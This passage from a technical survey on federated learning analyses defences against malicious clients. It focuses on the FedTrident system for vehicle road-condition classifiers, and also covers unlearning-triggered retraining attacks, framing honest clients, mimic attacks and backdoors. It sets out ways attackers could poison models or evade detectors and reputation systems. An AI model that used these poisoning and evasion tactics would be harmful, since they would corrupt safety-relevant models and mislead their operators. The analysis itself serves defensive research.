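Attackers can also use removal to waste the operator's time. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021) showed this in *Hard to Forget* for models trained centrally on data from many users. The system they attacked handles each deletion with an approximate correction, which is about a thousand times faster than retraining. It adds an upper limit on each correction's error to a running total and retrains from scratch when the total exceeds a threshold. An attacker makes small changes to its own training data so that deleting them adds as much as possible to the total. If the threshold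 is 1 and a normal deletion adds 0.001, the system can handle about 1,000 deletions before it retrains, but if each manipulated deletion adds 0.3, the fourth one triggers retraining.

When the server orders removals, attackers can let the detector catch them one at a time, so that each one requires its own recovery. If a recovery with FedRecover takes 222 rounds of work from the honest clients, compared with 2,000 for retraining, ten recoveries take 2,220 rounds, more than retraining once. FAST needs no client rounds, but each removal still takes computation and may slightly damage the model.

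FedUP sets a minimum interval between removals. If the server detects more attackers during the interval, it waits until the end and then removes all of these clients' influence in one step. Romandini and colleagues suggest an interval of about 10 rounds because FedUP usually restores accuracy within a few rounds. If a recovery takes three rounds, attackers can keep the system in recovery for at most 30% of the time. A method that needs hundreds of rounds to recover would need a much longer interval.

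The theorem that FedUP resists such attacks means only that this limit exists. It does not bound the damage, and the reported experiments do not cover repeated triggering.

The limit can keep a poisoned model in use for longer. Suppose the server repairs the model in round 100 and detects another attacker in round 101. It can expel this client immediately but has to wait until round 110 to remove the client's influence. In the meantime, training by honest clients may undo much of the damage to the ordinary task but can leave a backdoor in place. Waiting is therefore much riskier after a backdoor attack, and the operator should keep using an older, trusted model until the repair is complete.

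Waiting also complicates FedUP's comparison of malicious and honest models. The server should save both the expelled attacker's last model and the honest average from the same round. Otherwise, the comparison would mix the attacker's influence with nine rounds of normal training.

### Framing honest clients

An attacker may also try to get honest clients expelled. The evidence for this threat is indirect and comes from false alarms and the rules servers use to assign blame.

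Framing honest clients could help attackers gain a majority. If four of ten clients are malicious and the server wrongly expels two honest ones, the attackers make up half of the remaining eight, and robust aggregation loses its guarantee. When Romandini and colleagues tested FedUP on wrongly expelled clients, accuracy on test data fell by at most two points and the model recovered within two to five rounds. But they removed only one honest client at a time and avoided cases that would have left equal numbers of honest and malicious clients.

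Systems that penalize a whole group are probably the easiest to exploit. In SMTFL, the system with an encrypted archive, all three members of a group lose a point if their combined update harms the model. Attackers could behave honestly except when they share a group with a chosen victim. With 150 clients, a quarter of them malicious, the victim would have a malicious partner in about 44% of rounds, while each attacker would meet the victim in only 1.3%. The victim would then have by far the worst record. This attack is inferred from the scoring rule and has not been tested.

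*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) describes a similar reputation system. If the model's error jumps, every client that took part in the previous round loses reputation. Honest clients regain theirs in later successful rounds, whereas attackers keep taking part in bad ones. That reasoning also assumes that attackers don't choose when to attack. The server selects low-reputation clients less often, so a framed client has fewer chances to regain its reputation. An operator can make framing harder by hiding from clients who else is in the round and by testing suspects separately before expelling them.

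Attackers could also avoid detection by copying an honest client. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) introduced the mimic attack, in which all malicious clients send copies of one honest client's update. This gives that client's data too much weight, and the server can't filter out the copies because they are identical to an honest update. The attack works only on non-IID data. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) tested five attacks and found that a version of the mimic attack was often the most damaging against several defences. A detector that treats very similar updates as a sign of collusion might expel the honest client along with its imitators. However, attackers have to see an update before they can copy it, and encrypted connections to the server should normally prevent that.

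When clients check one another, malicious ones can make false accusations. *EIFFeL* (2021), a form of secure aggregation, includes rules for handling these. Each client splits its update into secret shares for the others, who jointly check that the hidden update passes a public test, such as a limit on its length. In a group of 20 hospitals, EIFFeL allows for at most five malicious ones. If six or more hospitals report invalid shares from the same member, at least one accuser is honest, so the server marks the accused as malicious. With fewer accusations, the accused publishes the disputed shares so that anyone can check them. This reveals at most five of an honest hospital's shares, and reconstructing its update takes six. A hospital that accuses six or more others is itself marked as malicious.

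With these rules, false accusations alone can't get an honest client expelled. A client can also dispute the server's final verdict using the public record. But EIFFeL doesn't protect an honest hospital whose update fails the public test because its data are rare.

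## Detection, expulsion and repair in one system

Most methods described so far do only part of the operator's work. FAST, for example, repairs a model but needs the attackers to be identified first. FedTrident, published in March 2026, detects malicious clients, expels them and removes their past updates. Its clients are vehicles that train a classifier to recognise road conditions from camera images. The attackers relabel images of dangerous roads as safe, for example standing water as dry, so that cars using the model may drive too fast.

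FedTrident grew out of two earlier systems. *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) presents FLARE, which expels a vehicle after a fixed number of suspicious updates. The same researchers replaced this count with a rating in *DEFEND* (2025). Neither system repairs the model. Other recent defences do less. *GShield* (2025) describes a filter that compares updates with a learned pattern of honest behaviour. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) presents FL-LTD, which tracks how clients' losses change over time and, by design, expels nobody.

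| Defence | Detects | Expels | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GShield, FL-LTD | Yes | No | No |
| FLARE, DEFEND | Yes | Yes | No |
| FLDetector | Yes | Yes | By full retraining |
| FAST, subtraction with distillation | No | No | Yes |
| SMTFL, SlideFU, FedTrident | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*FedTrident* presents its system as the first to combine detection, expulsion and repair for road-condition models. SMTFL and SlideFU had already combined all three for other image classifiers in 2025.

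### Finding the relabelled classes

A classifier's last layer has one output per class, and each output has its own weights. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) explains why false labels leave their clearest traces in this layer. With the usual loss function, the error at output $i$ is $p_i-y_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others.

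Suppose the model assigns a photo of a flooded road probabilities of 0.7 for water and 0.1 for dry. An honest vehicle computes errors of −0.3 for water and +0.1 for dry, so its training strengthens "water" and weakens "dry". An attacker that labels the photo as dry computes +0.7 and −0.9, so its training does the opposite. Both compute the same errors for all other classes.

In a large network, this conflict is hard to see among millions of other weights. Jebreel and colleagues trained the same client twice, once honestly and once with photos of cats labelled as dogs. The two updates had almost the same length and pointed 0.4 degrees apart. When they compared only the weights of the cat and dog outputs, the angle was 115 degrees, and the poisoned update was almost three times as long as the honest one.

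FedTrident's server therefore looks for the two outputs over which the vehicles disagree most. Let $\Delta_{k,l}$ be vehicle $k$'s change to the weights of output $l$, and $\mu_l$ the average change over the $M$ participants. The score of the output is

$$S_l=\Bigl(\sum_k\lVert\Delta_{k,l}\rVert\Bigr)(1+I_l),\qquad I_l=1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_k\cos(\Delta_{k,l},\mu_l).$$

Suppose the lengths add up to 10 for "ice" and 9 for "water", but the average cosine is 0.9 for ice and only 0.2 for water. The scores are 11 for ice and 16.2 for water. DEFEND, which used only the lengths, would have ranked ice first. The server takes the two outputs with the highest scores as the attackers' source class (the true label) and target class (the false label).

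It then compares the vehicles only by their changes to the weights of these two outputs. A Gaussian mixture model describes the changes as two overlapping clouds of points and estimates how likely each vehicle is to belong to each cloud. The server leaves the denser cloud out of the average, because attackers with the same goal tend to send similar updates. Attackers who control their updates directly could try to spread them out so that the honest cloud is the denser one.

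FedTrident always splits the vehicles into two groups, even when a round contains no attackers. Liu and Papadimitratos had chosen a different clustering method for FLARE to avoid this problem. In FedTrident's tests, 30 of 100 vehicles are malicious and 20 take part in each round, so early rounds almost always include attackers. Once the server has expelled the attackers, every further split separates honest vehicles from one another.

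### Discarding a bad global model

As an optional safeguard, the server tests the new global model on labelled images. It measures the attack success rate (ASR) and the source recall, the share of source-class images that the model classifies correctly. If recall falls or the ASR rises by more than ten percentage points in one round, the server returns to the previous model.

The printed algorithm needs three corrections. It discards the model unless recall *rises* by at least ten points, which would stop almost all training. It also treats the less dangerous of the two classes as the source, although the attackers relabel the more dangerous one, so the test would measure the wrong mistakes. Finally, it saves the discarded model's scores as the baseline for the next round. If recall fell from 80% to 60%, the server would reject that model but could accept an equally bad one in the next round.

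### One vehicle's rating

Each vehicle starts with a rating of 0.80. It gains 0.05, up to a maximum of 1, whenever the server accepts its update. When the server flags an update, it deducts 0.15 multiplied by the number of consecutive flags, so three flags in a row lower the rating by 0.15, then 0.30, then 0.45. The server expels the vehicle when its rating reaches zero. DEFEND uses the same reward but deducts 0.20 for every flag.

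Here is the history of an invented attacker that the detector misses twice:

| Appearance | Server's decision | FedTrident rating | DEFEND rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | Flags | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 3 | Accepts | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 4 | Flags | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Flags | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 6 | Flags | 0, expelled | 0.10 |
| 7 | Flags | – | 0, expelled |

With 20 of 100 vehicles taking part in each round, a vehicle appears about once every five rounds, so its sixth appearance comes at around round 30. If the server flags an attacker every time it appears, it expels the attacker after the third appearance, compared with the fourth under DEFEND.

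FedTrident is slower than DEFEND to expel a client whose flags are isolated. If the detector flags an attacker at every second appearance, starting with the first, FedTrident expels it at its 15th appearance and DEFEND at its ninth. A vehicle appears only about 12 times in the 60 rounds of the tests, so under FedTrident such an attacker could well stay until the end.

The leniency protects honest vehicles from occasional false alarms, but not from frequent ones. If false alarms occur at random, an honest vehicle's rating falls in the long run once the server flags more than about 21% of its updates. With 20 participants, that is just over four honest vehicles per round. A server forced to split updates into two groups could easily flag that many after the attackers have gone. The published metrics cover the model's performance, not the number of honest vehicles expelled.

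### Subtracting a running sum

Expulsion triggers the repair. In the example, the server accepted two malicious updates, at appearances 1 and 3, and these are still in the model. The derivation starts from subtraction with reweighting. Suppose the server gives $M$ vehicles equal weight in each round, and let $\bar\Delta(t)$ be their average update and $\Delta_a(t)$ the attacker's. A correction $\varepsilon_t$ stands for the attack's effect on the honest vehicles' updates. After $T$ rounds, the model without the attacker would be

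$$w'=w_0+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\frac{M}{M-1}\bar\Delta(t)-\frac{1}{M-1}\Delta_a(t)+\varepsilon_t\right].$$

FedTrident treats $M/(M-1)$ as 1 and leaves out the corrections. Let $G_t$ be the number of updates the server accepted in round $t$. The repaired model is then

$$w'\approx w_T-\sum_t\frac{\Delta_a(t)}{G_t},$$

where the sum covers only rounds in which the server accepted the attacker's update.

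The first simplification usually causes little error. Suppose 19 honest vehicles return +0.2 for some parameter and an attacker returns −0.3. The average is 0.175 instead of the 0.2 it would be without the attacker. FedTrident's subtraction brings it to 0.19, and further training can correct the remaining difference.

The missing corrections are zero in the attacker's first malicious round and matter more the longer the attacker stays. In the one-parameter example used for FAST, subtraction after the first round gives 2.67, compared with 2.00 for retraining. After the fourth round, subtraction gives −2.40, compared with 0.25 for retraining. Early removal also gives honest vehicles more rounds to correct the remaining error. If the server expels an attacker in round 59 of 60, they have almost no time to correct it.

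The server stores only one running sum per vehicle and adds each accepted update to it, as in subtraction with distillation. For 100 vehicles and ResNet-18, a standard image network of about 43 megabytes, the sums take 4.3 gigabytes. Storing all 1,200 updates from 60 rounds would take 51 gigabytes.

To repair the model, FedTrident divides the running sum of the expelled vehicle's accepted updates by the average number of updates accepted in the relevant rounds. This is inexact when that number varies. Suppose the server accepted an update of −4 from the attacker in a round with ten accepted updates, and one of −1.6 in a round with 16. These changed the model by −0.4 and −0.1, or −0.5 in total. Their sum is −5.6, and dividing it by the average of 13 gives −0.43. The printed algorithm divides by all 20 participants instead, which gives only −0.28.

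The server can get the exact result, −0.5, without extra storage by dividing each update by $G_t$ before adding it to the sum. *FedTrident* is therefore wrong to justify its approximation by saying that an exact calculation would require every update separately. The server should also add updates to the sums only after the new global model has passed its test. The printed algorithm adds them first, so it could later subtract updates that never became part of the model.

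### How well FedTrident works

The tests used six networks and three tasks: classifying a road's friction, material and unevenness. Each task had about 57,000 to 59,000 training photos from a public collection. The attackers relabelled water as dry, gravel as asphalt, or severely uneven roads as smooth. The table gives percentages averaged over all 18 combinations of network and task.

| Training | Source recall | Attack success | Overall accuracy |
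|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 76.3 | 5.2 | 80.3 |
| Plain averaging under attack | 33.4 | 40.9 | 70.7 |
| DEFEND under attack | 71.6 | 8.1 | 76.8 |
| FedTrident under attack | 81.1 | 3.4 | 79.1 |

FedTrident had the best source recall and ASR in every combination. On average, it improved recall by 9.49 percentage points and ASR by 4.47 over the best of eight baselines, which included the median, Krum and DEFEND.

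It also had higher source recall than training without any attack, which could be a sign of overcorrection. Subtracting too much of an update that weakened "water" would make the model more likely to answer "water", even on roads that are not flooded. The slightly lower overall accuracy is consistent with this, but the safeguard could also have favoured models with high source recall. The tests did not include a model retrained with only the 70 honest vehicles, which would be a better comparison.

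Liu and Papadimitratos also measured accuracy with a weight that grows with the distance between the true and the predicted class. Mistaking ice for dry road counts about 4.6 times as much as a correct answer, and mistaking a wet road for a dry one about 1.4 times. By this measure FedTrident scored 71.3%, compared with 72.5% without an attack. The weights are the same in both directions, so mistaking a dry road for ice counts as much as mistaking ice for a dry road, which is far more dangerous.

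#### What each part contributes

The ablation switched off parts of the system on three of the six networks. These are the averages over the three tasks, in per cent, with DEFEND's results on the same networks for comparison:

| System | Source recall | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Detection only | 68.5 | 10.4 |
| Detection and expulsion | 79.8 | 5.8 |
| Detection, expulsion and repair | 84.6 | 3.1 |
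| DEFEND | 79.8 | 5.2 |

Expulsion helps most, probably because it gives attackers no further chance to evade the detector. Repair adds another 4.8 points of recall. Without repair, FedTrident does no better than DEFEND on these networks, so its improved detector and rating made no visible difference there. They may matter more on the other three networks, where DEFEND did worse, but there is no ablation for those.

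#### More attackers, skewed data and changing attacks

With DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer network, FedTrident's ASR stayed below 8% on all three tasks as the share of attackers rose from zero to 40%. The ASR with plain averaging reached 46 to 55%. *FedTrident* assumes that fewer than half of all vehicles are malicious. DEFEND's tests went up to exactly half, where its ASR reached almost 20% on one task.

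The evidence on non-IID data is weaker. Results hardly changed between IID data and a Dirichlet parameter of 1, which *FedTrident* calls strongly non-IID but Jebreel and colleagues call mild. In Jebreel and colleagues' extreme case, where each client had data from only one class, the attackers' updates lay close to those of honest clients with the target class, and separating them required a different clustering method. Vehicles that drive only on dry roads could cause the same difficulty.

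In another test, the attackers relabelled water as wet for ten rounds and as dry for the remaining 50. FedTrident kept the ASR at 2.9%, compared with 10.2% for DEFEND. FedTrident's average ASR was 0.6% on a combined task of 27 classes. But in all these tests the attackers shared one goal at a time. If two groups relabelled different pairs of classes in the same round, the server would still examine only two outputs and could miss one of the groups.

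### Test images and verified identities

Unlike detection by clustering, the test of the global model requires the server to have labelled images of every class, since the attackers may choose any pair of classes. Jebreel and colleagues object that creating realistic test data requires knowledge of the clients' data, which federated learning is supposed to keep from the server. A carmaker could collect images with its own test vehicles, though rare conditions would take longer to cover. *FedTrident* describes only training and test images, so the test of the global model may have used the same images as the final evaluation, which would make the results look better than they should.

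The rating and the running sum both require the server to recognise a vehicle from one round to the next. FedTrident relies on a certificate authority that registers each vehicle and gives it pseudonyms lasting minutes or hours. The server can link a vehicle's updates within one training job but not across jobs. If an attacker could change its pseudonym during a job without the server linking the old one to the new one, it would get a new rating of 0.80 and leave its old sum behind. When the server expels a vehicle, it can report the pseudonym to the authority, which can revoke all of that vehicle's credentials and so keep it out of other training jobs too.

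### Changes for backdoors and encrypted updates

FedTrident was designed for false labels on ordinary images, and its tests did not include backdoors. A backdoor attacker can label its ordinary images correctly, so only the images with the trigger conflict with honest training. The trigger may also work on images from many classes, which leaves no single source class to find. *FL-Defender* (2022), which looks for traces of both kinds of attack in the last layer, could replace FedTrident's detector, as could MASA, which makes each model unlearn its ordinary task. The server's test would need images with the trigger, but the rating and the subtraction could stay as they are.

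Secure aggregation would disable all three parts, because they need each vehicle's own update. As a compromise, vehicles could leave only the last layer unmasked, which in ResNet-18 with six classes has about 3,000 of the 11 million parameters. That layer would still reveal something about where a vehicle has been, since Jebreel and colleagues note that its gradients can show which classes a client has. The server could detect and expel attackers, but it could subtract their updates only from the last layer. For the rest of the network, it would have to return to a checkpoint or divide each running sum between two servers, as in the possible extension of DSFL.
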